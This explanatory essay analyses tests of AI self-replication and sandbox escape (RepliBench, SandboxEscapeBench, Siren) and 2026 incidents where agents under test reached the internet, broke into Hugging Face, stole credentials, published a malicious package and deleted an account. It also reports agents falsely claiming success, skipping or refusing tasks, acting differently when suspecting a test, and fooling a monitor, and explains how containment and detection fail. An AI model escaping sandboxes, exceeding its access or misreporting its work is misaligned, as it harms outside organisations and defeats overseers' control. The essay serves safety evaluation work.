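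As the last section described, 11 of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Success rose with general ability as measured by the LiveBench benchmark (correlation 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

But the first two milestones were easy, which limits what the experiment shows about escape. The instructions contained the address and login for the service that handed out the target machine. The weights were in a folder inside the agent's own project, so the experiment did not test exfiltration. The paper does report runs of what it calls self-exfiltration, in which an agent working on something else learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself elsewhere. The paper uses the term to mean that the agent did this without being told to, which does not imply that it overcame any protection around the weights.

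Pan and colleagues think that earlier tests failed to bring out what models could do. As evidence, they point to their success with models that rank well below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0, both of which had done poorly on their developers' own replication tasks. This is suggestive, but the tasks were different too. A weaker model may succeed because it has a better agent built around it or because it was given the password, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know enough about the companies' set-ups to say where those tests fell short.

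RepliBench and the Fudan study seem to contradict each other. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and had three raters score each for how well it measured what it claimed to measure, how much of the subject it covered and how far its results would generalise. They counted the Fudan study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, and called the overall case "speculative".

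The two studies may not disagree, because the same model could copy itself onto an open machine, as in the Fudan test, and then fail an identity check, as in RepliBench. RepliBench covers more kinds of obstacle, while the Fudan test combines its steps into one task. Neither tests whether an agent can acquire resources, avoid detection and keep running over a realistic series of obstacles. Uuk and colleagues make the same point, and call the remaining gap between completing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "substantial".

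Their verdict on RepliBench is more lenient than their scoring guide implies. The guide gives testing replication "via isolated subtasks with no end-to-end integration" as an example of insufficient coverage. That fairly describes RepliBench, but only one of the three raters scored it that low.

### Newer tests of the chain

Researchers ran several tests in 2026 that combined more of the steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two scenarios that give an agent a reason to replicate. In one, the agent has to balance the load on a busy AI service. In the other, an automated process keeps scaling down the services the agent has deployed.

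In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed a simplified version of the whole sequence. On a sealed network of eight machines imitating such devices, it reached all eight in four of five trials.

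The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits of the test that the researchers stated. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication or hacking, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed.

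Kurtzer has a point about self-replication. GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Shutting down the separate server would have stopped the spread. But the objection doesn't undermine the comparison between models. Under the same easy conditions, the small models could do most of the parts but could not put them together, while a larger model could. Testing the parts separately would have largely missed that difference.

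### The inability argument

Developers and governments want tests like these partly so that they can say a model is safe to release. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that would require safeguards, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out. A developer whose model lacks the capability can offer a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, based on inability. With a test like RepliBench, it runs roughly as follows:

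1. To escape and replicate, a model needs every one of the listed components.
2. The tasks measure those components.
3. The evaluators tested the model at full strength.
4. The model fails at least one component.
5. Therefore the model cannot escape and replicate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise can fail. The UK AI Security Institute is therefore right to say only that, under its own breakdown of the problem, a model that can't do all the tasks "likely" can't replicate.

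The first premise is the weakest. A fault tree contains only the routes that its designers thought of, and RepliBench's treats some steps as required that an agent could skip. Its resources branch includes renting computers and passing identity checks, but an agent that spreads over badly protected household devices doesn't have to do either. The weights branch doesn't matter much for a model whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses stolen credentials to keep calling a model on its developer's servers doesn't need the weights either, although the developer can cut it off.

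Human help is another unlisted route. The institute noted that models would face significant barriers in the financial system "without human enablers". An accomplice, or someone the agent pays or deceives, could pass the identity check on its behalf, which would remove the obstacle that stopped every model in 2025.

*Gemma 2* reports an experiment on deception in which volunteers chatted with a model that they thought was there to help them learn, but that had a hidden goal. Gemma 2 27B persuaded 34% of them to click a suspicious link and 11% to run unreadable code in their browsers. The same model could not install a Bitcoin wallet. The researchers suspect that volunteers were trusting because they had signed up through a research platform, so strangers elsewhere would probably be warier. Still, an agent can ask many people and needs only one of them to help.

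The second premise, that the tasks measure the components, is sounder than one might expect. Mocks are usually easier than the real thing, which undermines a claim that a model *can* do something but strengthens a claim that it can't. If a model can't fool a simple imitation of an identity check, it is unlikely to fool a real one. Failure is weaker evidence when the test is harder than the real task in some respect, for instance because the sandbox lacks a tool that the agent could get outside. If a model has to draw an identity card with a basic graphics program, the result depends partly on the program.

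It is difficult to tell whether a model performed at its full ability. The institute's evaluators saw models claim to have finished a task without having done anything, skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Others handed in incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to. All of this lowers the score without showing a lack of ability. A subtask skipped without comment is harder to spot than an open refusal because it looks like a mistake.

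A model may also score below its ability because the agent built around it is poor. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of one hacking agent, and the agent's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points with no change to the model. The improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A safety case that relies on a model narrowly failing a test could therefore become invalid after two weeks of work on the agent alone.

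The fourth premise depends on what "fails" means. A model that misses the 50% threshold on a family may still sometimes succeed at it. At a pass@10 of 30%, an agent with ten attempts would succeed in nearly a third of cases, which wouldn't stop an agent that can keep trying. The argument holds only if success on some component is so rare that retries don't help, and ten failures in a row are too few to establish that.

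The argument is stronger when the model fails more components and when those components are harder to bypass. In 2023, models failed almost every component, so a model that found an unlisted way past one obstacle would have met another. By the time of RepliBench, the institute thought that only a few key tasks were holding models back. The identity check is probably the easiest of these to avoid. Strong protection around a closed model's weights is much harder to bypass, so a safety case deserves more confidence if it rests on a well-tested failure to get past that protection.

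### Why passing every part is not enough

The reverse inference, from passing all the parts to being able to escape, is also unsafe. The institute explicitly declines to make it.

One reason is that evaluators usually start each task from a clean state, so an agent that has to install a model finds the files complete and in the right place. In a real attempt, it would start from whatever it had produced in the previous step, which might include a missing file or a server that is slightly too small. It would also have to remember what it had done and notice its earlier mistakes. UK AISI saw the same problem in biology, where models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a laboratory design but had trouble joining them in the correct order.

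Some requirements also apply to the escape as a whole. An agent has to remain unnoticed from the first step to the last, and separate tests that each begin with a clean record don't measure whether it can.

Even without these difficulties, the chance of completing a chain is lower than the chance of completing any one step. Suppose a hypothetical model obtains weights in 90% of tests, obtains resources in 80%, installs itself in 90% and keeps running in 70%. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, its chance of completing all four is about 45% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). The model would fail more than half the time, despite averaging 82.5% on the individual steps.

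Suppose the first score is high only because the mock test left the weights file unprotected, and that against real defences the model would obtain the weights only 20% of the time. The estimated probability of completing all four steps then falls to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10.

The designers may also have left out a route, such as persuading an insider to hand over the weights. If this works half the time, independently of the first route, both routes fail with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The first step then succeeds with a probability of 0.6, and the whole chain with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30.

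| Case | Weights | Resources | Installation | Persistence | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Real defences around the weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Real defences and a second route | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

One wrong score makes the estimate more than four times too high, and a route left out of the analysis then triples the true figure. An evaluator who made both mistakes would report 0.45 when the answer was 0.30. That is less wrong than making only the first mistake, but only because the two errors happen to partly cancel, which evaluators can't count on.

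The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the original four scores allow any chance of completing the chain from 0.30 to 0.70. The chance can't exceed that of the hardest step, 0.7. It is lowest when the failures never coincide, because their probabilities then add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and leave 0.3 for success.

The steps of a real escape are probably related. An agent that is good at recovering from errors will tend to do well at all of them, which raises its chance of completing the whole escape. What it learns in one place can also help it in the next. In Zhou and Freeman's study, according to 华尔街见闻, passing debugging notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate for installing the model from 45% to as much as 84%. But a noisy theft of the weights may make later steps harder by alerting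 people who would otherwise have overlooked a new server.

Retries matter even more, because the same benchmark scores can imply very different chances of completing the whole chain. An agent with a pass@10 of exactly 50% on each of four steps completes the chain one time in 16 if it gets ten attempts at every step. With a single attempt at each step, it has a 6.7% chance of passing each one and completes the chain about once in 50,000 times.

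Copies of an agent can make those retries. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports on self-spreading agents in an isolated virtual network. Individual break-in attempts were fragile, but the active copies kept returning to difficult targets until one attempt worked. In the invented example, if each attempt at the chain had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

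Defenders can prevent retries by catching the agent when it fails. If an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and each failure has a 50% chance of getting it caught and permanently stopped, its overall chance of success is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, even with no other limit on attempts. If defenders catch 90% of failures, it drops to about 11%, barely more than the chance for a single attempt. How useful a component score is as a warning therefore depends heavily on how well the developer monitors its systems, which none of the component tests measure.

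## Weakened sandboxes inside stronger ones

Leaving the sandbox is one part of an escape that evaluators can test for real. They use a nested sandbox, which is a deliberately weak sandbox inside a stronger one. The agent works in the inner sandbox, and if it breaks out, the outer one still separates it from the evaluators' own machines.

The agent's commands run on a working operating system, so it gets real error messages and results. If it tries an escape route that the designers overlooked, the route works, whereas a simulator might return an error. The evaluators also don't have to guess whether an attempt would have succeeded, as they do with fake keys and simulated people.

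The drawback is that a planted flaw always has a solution, because the designers checked that it works, while a real sandbox may have no flaw that anyone could find. A success rate from a nested test is therefore the chance of escaping from a sandbox that has a certain kind of flaw. If an agent escapes from 90% of the sandboxes with a particular flaw, and 2% of the sandboxes in actual use have it, the agent would escape from about 1.8% of those in use by that route. The nested test measures the 90%, but finding the 2% would require a survey of real sandboxes.

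Knowing that there is a way out probably helps the agent too. An agent that recognises the sandbox as a puzzle has good reason to keep looking after its first ten ideas fail. In an ordinary sandbox, it might give up after an hour because it thinks, perhaps correctly, that there is no way out.

### Breaking out on request

The main nested-sandbox test of escape capability is SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, each with a container running inside a hardened virtual machine. The evaluators hide a piece of text in the virtual machine's files, where the agent can't read it without leaving the container. They tell the agent that it is in a container and should get out, but not which flaw to look for. Nobody is watching for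 intruders, so the agent doesn't have to avoid detection.

Four of the scenarios have flaws in the orchestration software, which manages many containers at once. Eight have flaws in the runtime, which starts each container and enforces its limits, and six have flaws in the kernel. Some of the flaws are careless settings, and others are old bugs that have been fixed in up-to-date systems. All of them are of publicly documented types and have known exploits, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can discover a new kind of flaw. UK AISI also keeps a private set of scenarios.

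A security expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. Two other experts rated them independently, and the three agreed well (0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Scenarios rated 1 or 2 should take a professional under half an hour, and the hardest should take one to two hours.

Each model had five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about half of all attempts. They handled the careless settings easily and succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%. No model solved any scenario at levels 4 or 5.

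That changed within two months, when Marchand and colleagues added results for newer models, which had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, while Opus 4.5 had solved 56%, apparently ten of the 18. The newer models had 40 times the token budget, so the improvement was not due only to better models.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
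|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |

The last four rates follow from the paper's count of failed attempts for each model, assuming each made the usual 90 attempts.

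On this benchmark, the original models' success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Many of the shorter attempts cost around $1. At that price, an escape costs $2.50 on average for a model that succeeds 40% of the time and $20 for one that succeeds 5% of the time. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring if nobody notices the failed attempts.

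To test how much of the difficulty lay in finding the flaw, the researchers also told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the flaw was and reran the scenarios. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models did much better when given this hint, so finding the flaw was their main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. The agents in the benchmark had no search tool. An agent with web access might look up some of what the hint supplied, which is one reason the benchmark scores may be too low.

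GPT-5.2, the newer model, did much worse than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Their transcripts are also consistent with reluctance. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 scenarios in its first reply, and about 46% of its attempts contained an apparent refusal. In 92.3% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did. The evaluators made no special effort to talk models out of refusing. So 27% may be a poor estimate of what GPT-5.2 could do, and a developer shouldn't cite it as evidence of inability.

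Requiring agents to submit the hidden text at least makes their successes trustworthy, because they can't pass just by claiming to have finished. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 86.7% of its failed attempts and submitted 94 wrong answers in one of them.

The successes don't show whether an agent could get past a security team, and they cover only one kind of boundary. AISI's *SandboxBench*, a smaller test of 15 challenges, also covers other ways out. Eight challenges involve breaking out of containers, three sending data through network filters, and four finding planted credentials. An agent that can't break out of its container could still do harm by getting data past a filter or finding credentials.

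### Whether the outer layer holds

A nested test is safe only if the outer sandbox holds on every run. If it fails on average once in 10,000 runs, testing six models on 1,700 scenarios each, or 10,200 runs, gives about a 64% chance of at least one breach.

During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unintended ways to reach the hidden text. Two relied on default login details that the evaluators had left in the virtual machine, and another relied on a kernel bug that belonged to a different scenario. The evaluators had missed these gaps even though they were security specialists building a test of sandbox escapes. The agents never got out of the virtual machine, and the evaluators closed the gaps and checked the transcripts of successful escapes for more.

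In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to break out of it, and in some cases the whole virtual machine froze. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts involved a sandbox that stopped responding, as did 47% to 65% of the other three new models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That is reasonable for judging risk, but it makes the score less useful as a measure of skill, since the model might have succeeded on a more stable machine. A frozen virtual machine also shows that an agent in the inner sandbox can disrupt the outer one without breaching it.

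A virtual machine also doesn't block network access by itself. The containers in SandboxEscapeBench could connect to the internet, so although the outer virtual machine protected the evaluators' computer, an agent could have contacted other people's computers without escaping the container.

The two layers should also work differently, because if both were ordinary containers on the same kernel, one kernel bug could open both. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and put further container isolation inside it. SandboxEscapeBench follows this pattern, but it doesn't test breaking out of the virtual machine, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model could escape the virtual machine.

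Evaluators could test the outer layer by placing it inside a third one, but then the third layer would be untested. At some point they have to rely on a layer that this model has never attacked. A good record with earlier models is only weak evidence that the layer will hold, because the new model may be more capable, which is why they are testing it.

Mythos Preview's escape from a secured sandbox computer shows why this matters. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model reached the real internet and posted details of what it had done. The researcher overseeing the test learned of the breach from an unexpected email.

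Anthropic later scanned its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for similar cases. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken the boundary to reach outside resources. It also found that models had used misconfigurations, but none had compromised outside systems by doing so. It has since moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and is using unreleased models to help test the software that runs its virtual machines.

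### Leaving without being asked

Agents in SandboxEscapeBench are told to escape. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in Siren, released in November 2026, to test whether agents escape without being told to. The agent gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment.

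The 26 weakened sandboxes include ordinary containers, containers with a substitute kernel, virtual machines and sandboxes built from Linux's own isolation features, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. They all run inside a hardened outer sandbox. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts tell the agent to search thoroughly or add time pressure, but none tells it to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what is outside. Combinations of sandbox, task, bait and wording make more than 1,700 scenarios, and every model faces the same ones.

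Imagine that an agent has to repair a program that can't connect to its database. The password is missing from the sandbox, but a badly set permission lets the agent open a folder on the host that contains an administrator's password. Siren has three measures for what happens next:

- Reaching outside, which means accessing something beyond the boundary or trying to. An agent that opens the host's folder has done this, even if it then closes it again.
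- Using what is found. The agent puts the administrator's password into the program.
- Misaligned use, which is using it when no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. If the instructions had given the agent charge of the whole machine, using the password might be a forgivable mistake. If they hadn't, it would count here.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for six models, all tested without the safeguards of the released products. The newest four, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

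An agent has to reach outside before it can misuse anything there, so these ranges limit how often reaching outside could have led to misuse. For the newest models, misaligned use followed in at most 7.6% of the scenarios in which they reached outside (1.6 divided by 21). In the rest, the model looked and went no further, failed to get anything, or used what it found in an arguably defensible way.

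A separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios measured the use of outside material on its own. Mythos 5 used such material in 39% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, and Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 each in just over 3%. The scenarios differed from Siren's, so these rates don't belong between Siren's other two measures, but they show the same large improvement.

The three measures are easy to confuse. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a Wired article saying that the newest models "fell for the honeypot" between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time. These models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but a reader would naturally take the quote to mean that they stayed inside in the other 98%. Someone deciding how strong a sandbox has to be should look at the first measure, because an agent that goes through every gap it finds will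 sooner or later touch something fragile. The third is better for judging the model's intentions.

Siren can't completely separate willingness from skill. An agent that never notices the gap gets the same score as one that notices it and decides to stay inside. This is the reverse of the problem with GPT-5.2, where reluctance may have looked like inability. The ambiguity matters most for small models such as Haiku 5.5, which might behave well partly because they fail to notice the gap. That explanation is less plausible for Mythos 5.2, the successor to two models that found the gap fairly often.

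### What changes the rates

The most useful experiments with Siren changed only the instructions. In one, Anthropic named the type of sandbox and added six rules about its limits, including one telling the agent to stop and say so if it lacked something the task needed. Each of the six models then reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. According to 杨, the rate for the newest four fell to about 2% or lower.

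Such a large effect from a few sentences suggests that many of the agents reached outside the sandbox because they took being able to do so as permission, rather than out of defiance. When Anthropic removed wording that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points.

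Anthropic also gave the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in its sandbox. Without it, an agent that lacked something it needed could only exploit a weakness or abandon the task. The tool cut the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. A third measure was auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's products that checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three measures in place, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

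Those zeros need the same caution as the 150 failed runs discussed earlier. Even if each came from 1,700 independent scenarios, the true rate could be about 0.18%. The scenarios aren't really independent, because they share 26 sandboxes, with roughly 65 scenarios per sandbox. A new kind of gap could produce behaviour that none of the 26 did.

Siren compared rules with no rules only in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. It never compared rules with a sound sandbox, so it can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall". 杨 reports Anthropic's own view that these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. Rules also help only with an agent that is inclined to follow them, and evaluators worry about escape mainly because some future agent might not be.

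### Suspicion of a test

An agent that finds a password just outside a broken sandbox might well suspect a trap. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, told Wired, as quoted by Slashdot, that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If so, Siren's rates are too high, because models that recognize the test do things they wouldn't do elsewhere.

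There is some evidence for the opposite. According to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on Siren, Anthropic cautions that newer models may behave better because they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a different honeypot, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

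If the two Mythos models differ in the same way, some of the improvement on Siren might not be real. Misaligned use fell at least eightfold between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and the extra line alone cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate about fivefold. But Siren's scenarios don't tell the model it is being tested, so an effect of that size would require the newer models to work this out for themselves in most scenarios. There is evidence that they sometimes do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post also criticises Anthropic's safety documentation for the model for giving little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on its behaviour.

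Better training is the other likely explanation for the improvement. O'Rahilly said that Anthropic had added material to its training to make models respect boundaries, and that this "could be a driving factor". According to 杨, the company hasn't established the cause. If the training scenarios closely resemble Siren's, the models may have learned this type of test better than they learned to respect boundaries in general. A fair test of that would use gaps and bait unlike anything in the training.

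### A simulated boundary

Anthropic tried a different design two months before Siren. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests. The company then built simulations to see whether its models would repeat the behaviour. Some of these simulations contained tasks that an agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox's boundary.

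In this kind of test, the boundary is simulated. An agent can try to cross it, but there is no working inner sandbox to break, so evaluators learn what the agent tries but not whether it would have succeeded. The main advantage is safety, because crossing the simulated boundary gives the agent no real access. The test has the same disadvantages as any simulated service.

An impossible task is also a demanding test of restraint, because an honest agent has to give up. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. Anthropic describes it as an outlier on tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. Mythos 5.1 did far better, and it and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning of any production model on a test for it.

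Mythos 5.1 looks worse on Siren than in the September results. Its rate of misaligned use on Siren is 12.7%, about half that of Mythos 5 and at least eight times that of the newest models. A developer who had seen only the September results might have thought the problem was largely confined to Mythos 5.

Some of the contrast comes from the comparison group. In September, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with the models available at the time, whereas Siren compared it with later models that had done much better. Anthropic also measured attempts to cross a boundary, while Siren measured misuse of what lies beyond it, so subtracting one rate from the other would be misleading. These differences don't explain the whole contrast, though. Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios, so it must have reached outside in at least that share of them, which means it does cross boundaries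 under some conditions.

Those conditions may explain the difference. When a task requires breaking the sandbox, the boundary is hard to overlook, and a model can refuse to cross it. In Siren, the agent may come across an open folder during routine work, with instructions that seem to put it in charge of the machine. The experiments with wording show how much such instructions matter. Mythos 5.1 may have learned not to break through barriers without having learned to stay out of off-limits areas that are left open.

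Another possible explanation is what the model believes about its surroundings. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. A working shell and a simulated one may give a model different clues about whether its environment is real, and those clues could make it more or less likely to misbehave. Anthropic could separate these explanations by running the same Siren scenarios once with working sandboxes and once with simulated ones. If Mythos 5.1 misbehaved equally often in both, the type of boundary would not be the reason.

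### Whether the bait creates the behaviour

A sceptic could say that Siren mostly measures Anthropic's skill at laying traps. The designers broke the sandbox, put a useful password outside it and wrote instructions that encouraged searching. The rates would have been higher with more attractive bait, and there would have been nothing to misuse without any.

The sceptic is right that the absolute numbers aren't real-world frequencies. Anthropic warns against reading them that way, and a 25.8% rate of misaligned use doesn't mean that Mythos 5 does this in a quarter of its ordinary work. Removing the broad grants of authority also made the model reach outside the sandbox less often, which shows that the designers' wording caused a good part of this behaviour.

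But evaluators can't learn what an agent does after containment fails unless they let containment fail. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that sandboxes are sometimes insecure in ways that are hard to anticipate, so agents will encounter vulnerabilities that nobody planted. claudenews similarly notes that although the test is artificial, its bait resembles real work, where a missing credential, a stalled task and a nearby shortcut often occur together. The incidents behind Anthropic's September assessment also began with a misconfiguration, and the company admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of misconduct that severe.

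The bait alone also doesn't explain the differences between models. All six encountered the same passwords and instructions, but their rates of misaligned use ranged from 0.6% to 25.8%.

Siren's results could be turned into a real-world estimate by multiplying the rate of misaligned use by how often an agent encounters a gap with something useful behind it. If that happens in one of every 1,000 tasks, and agents then misbehave as often as in Siren, a model with a rate of 1% would cause about 100 incidents over ten million tasks, and Mythos 5 would cause about 2,580. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and changing it would change both totals but not their ratio. A developer could lower both totals by repairing sandboxes, but would first have to find out how many are broken.

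## Tests that reached the real internet in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations or people. All the agents were doing hacking exercises, but they got online in different ways. OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic and Meta tested their models in sandboxes that they wrongly believed were sealed, and UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Only OpenAI's case is evidence that agents can break out of a sealed sandbox, but the others show what agents may do when internet access is already available.

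### A sealed sandbox with an unknown flaw

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype not meant for release, could find and exploit security flaws. The prompts asked for advanced exploitation, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21 and explained that the sandbox had no direct internet access. Agents could install software packages only through an internal server that kept copies of public ones.

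On July 8, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to ExploitGym, broke into its systems and took test solutions from its production database. OpenAI's technical report puts the main break-in between July 11 and 13. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and they downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also got into four accounts on other services, using credentials that the owners had accidentally made public.

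Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity in its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents first got online.

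There had been earlier warnings. In May, an agent stuck on a training task left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On June 27, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy agent traffic took the server offline on July 4. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again a day later through a different flaw.

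### Sandboxes wrongly believed to be sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. Six of those runs had reached real systems, in three separate incidents. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without Anthropic's cyber safeguards, though they still had their usual safety training.

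In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found that its first review had missed a set of runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

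| Model | Runs | What led it outside | What it did there | Why the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It couldn't find the hidden text, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data; deleted a user's account in one run | The company's site stopped responding, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
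| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document suggested that the target would install a software package that nobody had published yet | Published a malicious package under that name, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to open its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | The environment automatically shut down its target after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |
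| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It ran out of tokens |

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm in the first three incidents. Mythos 5's package was on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for less than an hour before PyPI removed it. Fifteen outside machines installed it in that time. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

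When Anthropic published its first findings, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations. Neither had detected the activity, which the testers had also missed at the time. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

The wider scan found all four known incidents, but this is only mildly reassuring. A scan that catches half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run and found that it would probably have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The scan is a separate tool, but it also uses Claude to read transcripts and could have the same weakness.

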